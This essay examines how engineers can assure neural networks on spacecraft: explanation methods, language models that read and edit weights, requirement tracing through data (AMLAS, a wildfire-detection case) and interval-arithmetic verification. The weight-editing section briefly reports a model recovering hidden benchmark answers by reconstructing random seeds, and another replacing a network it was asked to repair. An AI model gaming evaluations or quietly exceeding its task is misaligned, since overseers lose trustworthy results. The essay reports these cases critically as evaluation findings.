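A study with thirteen participants and a set of screenshots cannot give a reliable error rate for design reviews. But a spacecraft team can guard against this mistake with little effort by starting from the requirements instead of the diagram. For each limit, the reviewer asks for the block or line of code that enforces it, and records the link as missing if the limit appears only as a penalty in the training program.

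### Explanations of single answers

Space engineers have taken an interest in explainable AI for some years. The programme of a workshop that ESA (2021) held on spacecraft avionics and software includes a talk on trust through explainability. A common family of methods, feature attribution, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The simplest version covers one patch of an image at a time, runs the network again and records the difference:

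contribution of patch i = f(image) − f(image with patch i covered)

The Φ-sat-1 filter wrongly gave a partly frozen Aral Sea scene a 99% probability of being cloudy. If covering the clouds in the image lowered that probability to 97%, but covering the ice lowered it to 20% (both invented figures), a reviewer would know that the network had reacted to the ice. The accuracy figure alone would not show this. The reviewer could then ask for more training images of frozen lakes.

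The method can also mislead. If the scene contains two sheets of ice and either one is enough to make the network answer "cloudy", covering one doesn't change the answer, so both receive a contribution near zero. The grey patch used to cover the ice is also unlike anything in the training images, so the network may react to the patch itself. Even a correct map shows only where the network reacted, not whether it reacted to the ice's whiteness, smoothness, edges or something else. Each map explains a single image, so the reviewer cannot determine from any number of maps whether the filter loses fewer than 1.2% of images. Gariel and colleagues judged in 2023 that explanation methods do not make a network as understandable as conventional software.

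Attribution is more useful for a controller with only a few inputs, because control theory tells engineers what the contributions mean. Take a network that turns a satellite about one axis, using the pointing error θ and the turn rate ω. Close to the target, engineers can measure how strongly its output responds to a small change in each, and approximate the network as

torque = −k · θ − d · ω

For a satellite with moment of inertia I, the damping ratio is then d / (2√(kI)). At a ratio of 0 the satellite swings back and forth forever, and at 1 it settles without overshooting. With I = 0.04 kg·m², k = 0.0004 and d = 0.004, the ratio is 0.5, which is usually acceptable. If the network responded a fifth as strongly to the turn rate, the ratio would be 0.1 and the satellite would swing many times before settling.

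Oksanen did a fuller version of this calculation for the tractor that included the delay in its steering. The slower tractor had a damping ratio of zero, which explains the failures. The approximation holds only for small errors, so it gives little information about a large turn, during which the network may command more torque than the satellite's motors can supply.

### Language models that read and write weights

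*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported a more direct form of review. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights, and changes them or writes new ones, without a training algorithm. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in eight experiments. In one, the model received the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, with no tools, and correctly named the game the network played. It did the same for three other networks.

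In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) ranks the experiments by strength of evidence and places a repair among the strongest. A network that drove a car in a physics game had failed in all 256 attempts. Given the weights and a recording of one failure, GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a network for the game Breakout from scratch, which averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for a network that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps.

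Maier finds the reading experiments weaker. The prompt labelled each input, such as the player's position or an obstacle, and the first layer of weights had the same layout as the screen. If the weights for the player lie along the bottom row, the player is probably a paddle and the game is probably Breakout. The labels do not make the test unfair, because a spacecraft reviewer would also know what the inputs mean. But naming a network's task is much easier than finding a fault in how it performs the task, and a reviewer already knows the task. When GPT-6 Astra was tested on a question about behaviour, it failed in all four attempts to decide from the weights alone which of two language models flattered its users.

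The most widely reported result was a repair of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to analyse the weights and ran the model on practice problems, rather than reading the weights as it had read the game networks. Only three of the experiments involved reading raw weights without tools, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the repair amounts to a known technique, activation steering, which pushes a network's intermediate values in a chosen direction. The improvement is still real, but *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises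 a score may come from search rather than understanding, so a higher score does not confirm the explanation given for the edit.

Oksanen's tractor is the closest of these cases to a spacecraft controller. He gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the equations of the slower tractor and allowed each 25 simulated trials per session. Each model repaired the failing network in one session and started from 253 zeros in another. For comparison, he simulated pure pursuit, a conventional steering rule with one adjustable number.

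| Controller | Paths failed, of 512 | Largest error in cm | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 352 | over 200 | 252 |
| Repaired by GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 87 | 220 |
| Repaired by Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | over 200 | 25 |
| Written from zero by GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 60 | 53 |
| Written from zero by Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 134 | 50 |
| Pure pursuit | 0 | 38 | none |

All four of the language models' controllers later steered the real tractor without anyone intervening. The ones written from scratch are also far easier to review than a trained network. They have an inner loop that controls the steering and an outer loop that follows the path, as a control engineer might have designed them, and the control laws that the models stated matched the measured behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's "repair", however, deleted the trained network and replaced it with a controller of the model's own,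 so a team that accepted it would be flying a new design.

The two models could also analyse a trained network. Oksanen asked them whether changing each weight would make the steering more or less stable. GPT-6 Astra was right for all 248 weights that he scored, and Claude Fable 5.1 for 227. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra declined to assess 252 of 253 weights, saying that nobody can judge the effect of one weight in isolation. Each model took each test only once, so the results do not show how consistent the models' answers are.

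In ten further attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 had to repair the network without any simulated trials. It correctly identified the delay between the steering command and the wheels as the cause every time, but only two repairs worked, and three made the steering worse.

A controller that engineers can read may also not need to be a network. Pure pursuit had the smallest worst-case error in the comparison, and its average error of 7 cm was within the language models' range of about 5 to 9 cm. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that language models could write a strategy for a game as ordinary code before they could write it as weights. If a language model can state a control rule clearly, engineers can have it written as code and keep the usual trace from requirements to code. This helps less with image recognition, where teams often use a network because nobody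 can state a good rule.

### Exact answers and unseen photographs

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested the ability more broadly. Its benchmark, WEBench, contains 210 tasks, such as repairing a damaged network, merging two networks or checking a claim about one. GPT-6 Astra attempted each instance once. It could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. The researchers sorted the results by what determines the right answer.

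| What determines the answer | Example | Passed | Scored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Do these two networks always agree? | 448 | 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | Which known kind of fault damaged this network? | 256 | 271 | 94% |
| Behaviour on unseen real data | Does this repair restore accuracy on hidden photographs? | 514 | 742 | 69% |
| All instances | | 1,218 | 1,461 | 83% |

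An engineer could check many of the successful solutions step by step. In one task, a network contained six counters, and GPT-6 Astra had to find how many steps pass before each output repeats, a number that sometimes exceeded 10¹³. It read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods arithmetically. For example, counters with periods of 4 and 6 line up again after 12 steps. It solved all 20 instances without running the network. Such an answer holds for every input, like the proofs that formal verification specialists seek.

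The failures came almost entirely from networks that had learned from data. One task was to turn a classifier of 20 dog and cat breeds into one with ten classes, each combining two breeds that look alike. GPT-6 Astra gave each new class the average, or nearly the average, of the two breeds' weights, and all ten attempts failed. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for its true breed, 2 for the look-alike and 7 for an unrelated breed. The combined class scores the average of 10 and 2, which is 6, and loses to the unrelated breed. Taking the larger of each pair of weights works on eight of the ten networks, because the signals these weights multiply are never negative. GPT-6 Astra found this rule once the researchers told it about the signals. It knew the necessary mathematics but had submitted its first idea without testing it.

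Running the network seems to help. When the answer depended on unseen data, GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of the instances where it never ran the network and 20% of the instances where it did. The tasks differed between the two groups, so the gap may partly reflect their difficulty.

A design review would mostly involve reading networks and verifying claims about them. Results on unseen data were worse than average for both tasks, with 65 of 126 reading instances and 32 of 57 verification instances passed. In the verification task, GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of ten proposed repairs restored a damaged classifier's accuracy. It passed only 2 of 27 instances when the repairs came within 3 to 6 percentage points of the threshold. Engineers would face much the same decision if offered a corrected cloud filter with an accuracy close to the required 85%.

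These figures no longer reflect the best models. On 30 instances from ten tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29. On the 15 instances that involved unseen photographs, GPT-6 Astra passed 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had picked the instances on which GPT-6 Astra did worst, which exaggerates the difference between the two models, but 14 out of 15 is still a high score. The overall 83% may also be slightly too high, because it excludes 149 failures on problems that nobody had shown to be solvable under the rules. Counting them would lower it to 76%.

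WEBench uses small networks so that size could not explain a failure. The largest one trained on data has about 400,000 weights, while the Φ-sat-1 filter has room for about a million. Size clearly matters when a model reads weights without tools. Oksanen cites a test by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. In WEBench, the model used programs and handled networks with far more weights, but the benchmark provides no evidence about trained networks as large as the Φ-sat-1 filter.

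Reviewers also need to see how a language model reached its answer, because a correct answer alone would give a spacecraft team no reason to doubt the method. In early versions of some tasks, GPT-6 Astra worked out the random seed that had produced the original weights and used it to recover the hidden answers. It succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks. Passes on one task, naming a classifier's shuffled outputs, then fell from four in five to none.

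### Side effects of repairs

If a reviewer finds a fault, the next step might be to have a language model correct it. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, test whether such a correction spoils something else. Their 42 tasks cover networks from 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. The score starts from the improvement in the target behaviour and shrinks with the damage to other abilities, the size of the edit and the computing used. For damage D, the drop in performance on other tests, the score is multiplied by

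e^(−2.23 · D)

so a drop of 10% costs a fifth of the score.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing a network from zero | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fixing a specific fault | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Marasini and colleagues report that the models largely failed to make targeted fixes without damaging the network's general abilities. They publish only combined scores, so a low score could mean that the fix failed, that it damaged other abilities, or both. The scores are also lower bounds, because runs flagged by an automatic check for possible rule-breaking count as zero, and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only 9 of the 13 fixing tasks. The comparison does not include the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

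The low score for recognising impossible edits is a separate problem. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing at telling whether an obstacle was blocking a skill or the network had never learned it. The Φ-sat-1 filter, for example, had no fog in its training images and missed the fog over a salt flat. An edit may not be able to add a skill the filter never learned, and a language model that makes the edit anyway may change the filter's output on other scenes.

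*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports milder side effects. In its experiments, edits usually left a language model's general abilities intact, although the new skill did not carry over to differently worded prompts. One WEBench task is much like making a cloud filter treat fog over salt flats as cloud without discarding clear salt flats. The task was to edit an image classifier that tells cats from dogs so that it would label pugs as cats and leave all its other answers unchanged. GPT-6 Astra failed all four instances.

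### Questions about data from orbit

System engineers mostly want to know how often a network will be wrong in service, and the weights do not contain that number. For each possible image x, let P(x) be how often it occurs in orbit, and let e(x) be 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x)

An engineer who could read the weights perfectly would know how the network answers each image. To check the 1.2% limit on lost images, the engineer would still need data from orbit, or a good substitute, to establish which answers are right and how often each image occurs.

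| Question about a network | What the answer requires besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Does the filter ignore the infrared band? | Nothing, if every weight on that band is zero |
| Do the original and compressed networks agree on every possible image? | Nothing in principle, though the proof may be too hard for a large network |
| Does the controller settle when it is close to its target? | A model of the spacecraft |
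| Does the filter lose fewer than 1.2% of images? | Labelled images that represent the mission |
| Does the filter recognise fog over salt flats? | Images of fog over salt flats |

Engineers can still learn something about the training data from a network's weights. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the signals that passed through them during training. In one WEBench task, GPT-6 Astra used 96 of these stored values to reconstruct how the colours in the training photographs varied together. It then adapted the network to photographs with missing colour values, without seeing any photographs, and passed 49 of 50 instances. A satellite team could compare the stored values with those that the first images from orbit produce in the same layer. A large difference would indicate that the new camera's images do not resemble the training data,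 and the team could check this before labelling any of them.

Engineers can also use a language model's reading to choose which tests to run. If, according to the reading, the cloud filter relies almost entirely on brightness, they can try the filter on images of snow, salt flats and sunlit sea. The tests will show whether the reading was right and, if it was, how many clear images the filter would wrongly discard.

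## Tracing requirements through data and training

A team that cannot interpret a filter's million weights can still record who chose the training images, why they chose them, why the loss counts clear images double and which tests the filter passed. Supporters of extending the trace to data and training want each requirement linked to these records.

Their case is based on what a trace does for conventional software, where it makes engineers justify each part of a program and helps them find the part responsible when something goes wrong. A trace does not prove that a program is right. The rule that treats bright white pixels as cloud has a perfect trace and still discards clear images of Greenland. Links to data can serve the same two purposes. The Φ-sat-1 filter missed fog over a salt flat, and its training images contained no such scene. If the team had listed the kinds of scene the filter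 must handle and linked each to the images showing it, they could have seen before training that fog over salt flats had no images, provided that someone had thought to list it.

### Links with and without a counterpart

In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) made an early attempt to define these links. They started from the aircraft software standard DO-178C, under which engineers refine high-level requirements into a software architecture and low-level requirements. The low-level requirements must be precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl then looked for the equivalent of each item in a project that trains a neural network.

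| Conventional software | Counterpart for a network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Software architecture and low-level requirements | None; the training data, network architecture and learning configuration take their place |
| Source code | Code for the network's layers, written by people, and weights, produced by training |
| High-level tests | Validation and test images, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
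| Low-level tests | None |

Low-level requirements have no counterpart for a neural network because engineers train one when they cannot break a task such as "recognise cloud" into programmable steps. Without these requirements, engineers have nothing to run low-level tests against. The three substitutes still contain everything the training software needs to produce the network. The learning configuration includes the loss function, the learning rate, the random seed, and the software and hardware versions used.

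The simplest trace that Aravantinos and Diehl propose links the weights to the exact version of the data set that produced them, because teams easily lose track of this. Linking the data to the requirements is harder. A link from "detect cloud" to all 43,092 Φ-sat-1 images would not justify any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore put a "domain coverage model" between the requirements and the data. It takes the network's operational domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and divides it into smaller parts. Their example divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. For the cloud filter, the parts might be cloud over sea, forest, snow and salt flats. If thousands of images belong to one part, the division is probably too coarse, and if hardly any do, it is too fine or the data have a gap.

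The last trace covers trial and error. Suppose the first version of a filter loses 25 of 300 clear images, and a second version, trained with a heavier penalty for such losses, loses 15. The team links the second version to the first version's score and records the change in training. A reviewer can then follow the decisions that led to the final network without understanding its weights. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers could cheat by hiding the failed attempts and presenting the last version as the first.

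The computer safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the reviews as an appendix. One reviewer liked the idea of tracing each version to an improvement in score, but objected that a domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. The reviewer was right, because a training set can include fog over salt flats without the network learning to recognise it. To connect the data to the requirement, a team also needs test results and a reason to believe those results are sufficient.

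### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines these elements in a method developed at the University of York. AMLAS consists of a process and a set of templates for building an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The York researchers call it a safety case because they apply it to safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has six stages.

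| Stage | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the network's role and surroundings, and select the system safety requirements it must help to meet |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable requirements on the network |
| 3. Data | Write requirements for the data, then collect the data and check them |
| 4. Learning | Train several candidates, test them, choose one and record the reasons |
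| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | Test the network inside the complete system against the system safety requirements |

The stages run alongside development, and a failure in a later stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, if verification reveals a condition in which the network fails, the engineers may revise the requirements in stage 2 and collect more data in stage 3. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence produced by the process.

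Engineers draw the argument as a tree. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirements in a stated setting. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each, and they attach the assumptions. For instance, the claim that the data are sufficient has two parts: the data requirements are good enough to secure the network's safety requirements, and the collected data meet those data requirements. An evaluation of the data supports the second part, but only a written rationale supports the first, so a sceptical reviewer might naturally start there. A plain link between a requirement and a data set does not include this rationale, so reviewers cannot examine it.

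### ACTIONS, from safety requirement to test

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) take a neural network for satellites through all six stages in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*. The York researchers worked with Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow, on ACTIONS, a wildfire alert system for eight small satellites. A network on each satellite would mark burning pixels in the camera's images and send the fire's position and time to the ground. An alert is 5 kB and an image is 20.4 MB, so a satellite could send 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds, while 30 images would take an entire eight-minute pass over the ground station.

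ACTIONS is a payload network, but its errors could endanger people. A missed fire can grow out of control, and a false alarm can draw crews away from a real fire. The safety assessment led to four system requirements. The service must locate a fire to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It must identify 95% of the active wildfires that the camera captures. It must raise no more false alarms than FIRMS, NASA's existing fire information service, which the team put at an average of 52 a month. The team assigned the three-hour limit to the satellites' orbits and communications, and the other three requirements partly to the network.

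| Link | Missed fires | False alarms | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Identify 95% of active wildfires in the images | No more than FIRMS, 52 a month | Within 200 m |
| Network requirement | Identify 95% of fires that meet standard detection conditions | At most 52 a month | Every marked point less than 6 pixels outside the fire |
| Data requirement | Correct labels for all fires | Images with and without fires | Labels at most 6 pixels outside the fire |
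| Developers' test | 8 in 1,000 image tiles | 0 | Always under 6 pixels |
| Independent test | No failures reported outside cities | Many in every urban image | One failure outside cities |
| Simulated pass over Oregon | 0, 4 or 7, depending on the judging rule | 0, 27 or 96 | No figure |

The 6-pixel limit comes from the 200-metre requirement, because six 30-metre pixels span 180 metres. But the planned camera has a best resolution of 10 metres, and six pixels at that resolution would span only 60 metres. Because the derivation is recorded, an engineer can see which number to reconsider if the pixel size changes.

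The limit of 52 false alarms a month only partly reflects the original intention. It is the FIRMS average for the whole United States, out of about 5,000 detections, but ACTIONS was to watch only Oregon, which covers less than 3% of the country. A network that raised 52 false alarms a month in Oregon alone would probably be much worse than FIRMS, which it has to match. Limiting false alarms to 1% of detections would have come closer to the original intention.

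The system requirement covers all active wildfires in the images, but the network requirement covers only those that meet the Schroeder conditions, an accepted threshold for labelling fires in satellite data. The network's operational domain also excludes night and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. If a fire starts at eight in the evening, the network does not have to detect it until seven the next morning, eight hours after the three-hour limit has passed. The satellites would also miss some fires altogether because, by the design's figures, they move 35.7 km between images and each image covers at most 32.5 km. These gaps may be acceptable, since fire services have other sources of information, but whoever is responsible for the whole service needs to know about them and agree to them.

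#### The data

The team wrote ten data requirements under the headings relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. To satisfy the completeness requirement, the data must include combinations of five land types, three fire sizes, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons. That makes

5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,800 combinations

The developers' main test set had 1,000 tiles, so it could not include even one tile for each. Nearly all the images came from the Landsat-8 satellite, which passes over any given place at about the same time of day, so they can hardly have covered early morning, midday and late afternoon. For balance, the team required only a "suitable distribution" of samples, with no numbers, so almost any data set could meet the requirement.

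Accuracy was the weakest point. Software had labelled the fires, and nobody had corrected the labels by hand. The team knew that the software might label intense heat in cities as fire. They compared some labels with the images by eye and accepted the small level of error they found, although they had required all fires to be labelled correctly.

#### The tests

The developers' test gave excellent results partly because they divided the 8 misses by all 1,000 tiles to get a miss rate of 0.8%. That total included tiles without fire, which cannot contain a missed fire. The 95% requirement is still met if at least 160 of the tiles showed fire.

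The count of zero false alarms is less convincing. The developers scored each tile by intersection over union, the area where the network's answer and the label agree divided by the area covered by either. They recorded a false alarm only if the score for the pixels without fire fell below 0.99. A tile has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels. If a tile contains no fire and the network marks 23 pixels as burning, the score is

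(2,304 − 23) / 2,304 = 0.990

and the tile passes. At 30 metres per pixel, this false fire covers about two hectares, yet the network requirement counts any fire reported where there is none.

People from another organisation then chose verification images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairies. The network failed on every urban image, producing many false detections. It also failed on one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong place for reasons the team could not explain. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the assurance case should record this limit.

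The records from the data stage suggest a cause. If the labelling software marked hot surfaces in cities as fire, the network would have learned the mistake, and the developers' test would have missed it because its labels came from the same software. Tokyo also looks unlike the South American landscapes in the training data, so the labels may not be the only cause. But an engineer can use the records to identify which labels to check first, which would not be possible from the weights alone.

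The independent test had gaps too. The testers chose fires under 30 metres long, which are outside the network's operational domain, and fires over 100 metres long. They skipped most of the sizes in between, which the network is supposed to detect.

For the last stage, the team ran the network in a simulation that included hardware, using Landsat-8 images of Oregon. They had planned to compare its output with FIRMS, but FIRMS used satellite images taken at a different time, so they judged the output by eye under a generous, a moderate and a critical rule for doubtful cases. The network made 921 detections in the pass and missed fewer than 1% of the fires even under the critical rule, well within the requirement.

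Hawkins and colleagues say the network marginally missed the limit of 52 false alarms under the critical rule and met it under the other two. But the limit applies to a month, and the 96 false alarms under the critical rule came from one pass. Even under the moderate rule, two such passes would produce 54. About 3% of the detections under that rule were false, compared with 1% for FIRMS. The pass may have had unusually many fires, and the two services may count fires differently. Even so, the evidence supports only the claim about missed fires, at least outside cities, and not the claim that the network meets its false-alarm requirement.

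The assurance case presents each threshold with its rationale and evidence, so an outsider can find these problems, which is a strong argument for the method. But the team completed every stage possible before launch and still drew a conclusion about false alarms that its own figures contradict, so an assurance case also needs a reviewer who checks the arithmetic.

### Aerosafe and the missing European standard

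European space projects pass through formal ECSS reviews, at which the customer checks the work so far. AMLAS does not fully match these reviews. *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) presents Aerosafe, a version of AMLAS from the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space that places the learning, verification and deployment stages inside the reviews. Engineers must show that they have met the requirements of each step before moving on to the next. They manage data and versions throughout, so that a reviewer can tell which data set belongs to which network.

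The amount of work depends on the criticality category. Category C requires basic testing and documentation. For category B, the engineers also check whether the data are representative, and a separate team examines the requirements, the data, the network's accuracy and the risks of deployment. Category A adds formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring. ACTIONS is good evidence for using a separate team, since the developers' own tests had shown no problems in cities.

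Petrucci's summary of the categories is stricter than the ECSS definitions because it places major degradation of the mission in category B rather than C. A cloud filter that could discard most of its good images would therefore need an independent check on his scale but not on the ECSS scale. The presentation reports no trial of Aerosafe on a mission, and Petrucci lists changing data, rare cases, explainability and the cost of formal verification as unsolved problems. On the same day, MDA Space and Critical Systems Labs (2025) presented similar work on building a safety case for software that monitors telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends about its own condition.

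ESA is funding a project to test verification methods in three cases: detecting anomalies in telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. The Polish company KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space and ESA's technical centre ESTEC began work in April 2025 and want to extend the ECSS handbook and prepare for an industry standard. The ESA project site lists two talks on telemetry, in April and May 2026, but gives no findings for any of the three cases. The project therefore provides no evidence yet that tracing data and training leads to safer networks.

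The planned standard is ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation". ECSS (2025) listed it as a new document in production in October 2024, and a later ECSS chart still had it in production or planned in October 2025. ECSS is also restructuring all its standards, and says in its answers to common questions that it will publish the new edition by the end of 2026. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft was also unfinished in October 2026, when it was still a draft with a target date of 31 December.

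### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

Aravantinos and Diehl's own reasoning can be used to argue against this approach. If engineers use networks for tasks that nobody can break down into precise steps, they may have no complete requirement to trace from. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, discuss the example of a pedestrian. People easily recognise one, but no definition covers every case, such as a person in a costume, behind a pram or half hidden by a bus. "Cloud" is similarly hard to define, because thin haze turns gradually into cloud with no natural boundary.

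The people who label the data then face the same problem. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave the same label only 81% of the time. A network that reproduced the first set of labels perfectly would score 81% on the second. A trace that ends at the labels can be no more definite than the labels, although satellite images may be easier to label consistently than web pages.

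ACTIONS does not seriously test this objection. Its fire labels came from a set of written conditions on seven colour bands, so a conventional program could already do the task. The network learned to imitate that program using three bands.

One reply is to specify only part of the behaviour, an approach that Shahbeigi and Hawkins trace to Salay and Czarnecki. Engineers who cannot define cloud can still write requirements such as these for the filter:

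- Moving an image sideways by one pixel must not change the decision.
- Adding cloud to an image must not lower its probability of being cloudy.
- The filter must keep any image that three trained people independently call clear.

A tester can check each of these without a full definition and trace each to a user's need. Another study in the survey uses people as the standard for road scenes. If a human driver can still recognise an object in a distorted image, the network should too. Structured labelling tools can also make labels more consistent by helping people settle on what a concept includes.

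Shahbeigi and Hawkins also recommend satisfaction arguments, written explanations of why a lower-level requirement is enough to meet the one above it. For the false-alarm limit in ACTIONS, an engineer would have had to explain why 52 false alarms a month across the United States justifies 52 a month in Oregon. The engineer might have noticed the weakness when trying to write that explanation.

Conventional software rarely has a complete specification either, but a reviewer can read the program to find out what it does in the unspecified cases. With a neural network, engineers have to run tests. The objection therefore defeats any claim that a trace can show full agreement with what users want, but not the claim that engineers can trace and test the parts they can state.

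How many parts are enough is still an open question. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, one of whom helped to create AMLAS, find few concrete solutions for traceability in the literature. They also say that AMLAS sets out what engineers need to demonstrate but gives little detail on how to write good requirements for a network or judge whether they are sufficient.

### Gaps in a complete trace

Suppose a team has matched every requirement to suitable data and has a reason for including each image, and an independent team has confirmed the results. The team then trains a second filter in the same way but from a different random seed. Both filters are right on 92% of the test images. If they make mistakes on different images, they disagree on 16% of the set.

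The two filters have the same requirements, data, training decisions and overall score, so their traces differ only in the seed. Yet one may discard clear images of Greenland while the other discards clear images of salt flats. Testing each kind of scene separately would reveal this difference, but only for the kinds that someone thought to list. The trace does not determine what either filter will do with an image outside the tests.

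The argument also depends on the system requirements, which AMLAS takes as given. The ACTIONS team recorded the correctness of these requirements as an assumption for the overall safety case to justify.

Requirements are harder to trace in networks that steer a spacecraft, because many of these networks learn by reinforcement learning. Aravantinos and Diehl excluded this method, and AMLAS concentrates on networks trained on labelled data before deployment. Engineers could extend tracing to reinforcement learning by linking requirements to the simulated situations and to each term of the reward. For a satellite that must turn no faster than 2° per second, they could record the penalty for exceeding the limit, the simulated manoeuvres in which it applied and the highest turn rate in the tests. If that rate was 1.8° per second in 10,000 manoeuvres, they would have good evidence about manoeuvres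 of that kind, but they would not know whether some untested combination of pointing error and turn rate leads the network to command a faster turn.

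## Proving properties of a network mathematically

In formal verification, engineers try to prove that the satellite never turns faster than 2° per second from any starting point in a stated range. A proof would cover every combination of pointing error and turn rate in that range, whereas 10,000 simulated manoeuvres test only some of them.

Engineers have reason to prove a network's properties mathematically because even a large number of simulations can miss failures. If 10,000 randomly chosen manoeuvres all succeed, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would fail, and only if the satellite meets the same mix of manoeuvres in service. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) points out that random simulation, the usual way to test networks that steer spacecraft, never examines the inputs between the samples. Those inputs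 matter because researchers have found adversarial examples, which make a network fail unexpectedly even though they may differ only slightly from inputs it handles well.

With conventional code, testers can target the places where behaviour changes, such as the line that compares cloud cover with 70%. The aircraft software standard also requires them to measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a network, which does the same multiplications whatever the input. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) note in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a single random input can run 100% of the code.

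### Bounds on a single output

Let f be the function that a network computes. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and try to prove that

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y

For an attitude controller, X might contain every pointing error up to 30° combined with every turn rate up to 2° per second, and Y every torque the satellite's motors can supply. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) explains that many verification programs search for an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Such an input is a counterexample that engineers can examine, and showing that none exists proves that every input in X produces an output in Y.

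The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with the range of values it could take. Consider a network with one hidden unit that turns two sensor readings, x1 and x2, into a thruster command u:

u = 2 · max(0, x1 − x2) − 1

The thruster accepts commands from −1 to 1, so the property to prove is |u| ≤ 1. If x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, the difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The table shows this range carried through the formula with the original weight of 2, and again with a weight of 5.

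| Step | Range with weight 2 | Range with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Replace negative values with zero | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Multiply by the weight | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Subtract 1 | −0.8 to 0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

Four lines of arithmetic prove the property for every possible pair of readings when the weight is 2. When the weight is 5, the proof fails and the network does violate the property, because readings of 0.6 and 0.1 produce a command of 1.5. A tester who tried only the middle of each range, 0.5 and 0.2, would have missed this because the command there is an acceptable 0.5.

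A proof can also fail when the network is safe. Write d for x1 − x2, and suppose a later unit subtracts max(0, d) from 2 · max(0, d). Since d is positive here, the answer is always d, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated, so it allows the first to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest:

[0.2, 1.0] − [0.1, 0.5] = [−0.3, 0.9]

This range is three times too wide. In a deep network, the units of each layer share their inputs in the same way, so the excess grows with each layer. If each of five layers widened the range threefold, the final range would be 243 times too wide and would probably include unsafe outputs that the network can never produce.

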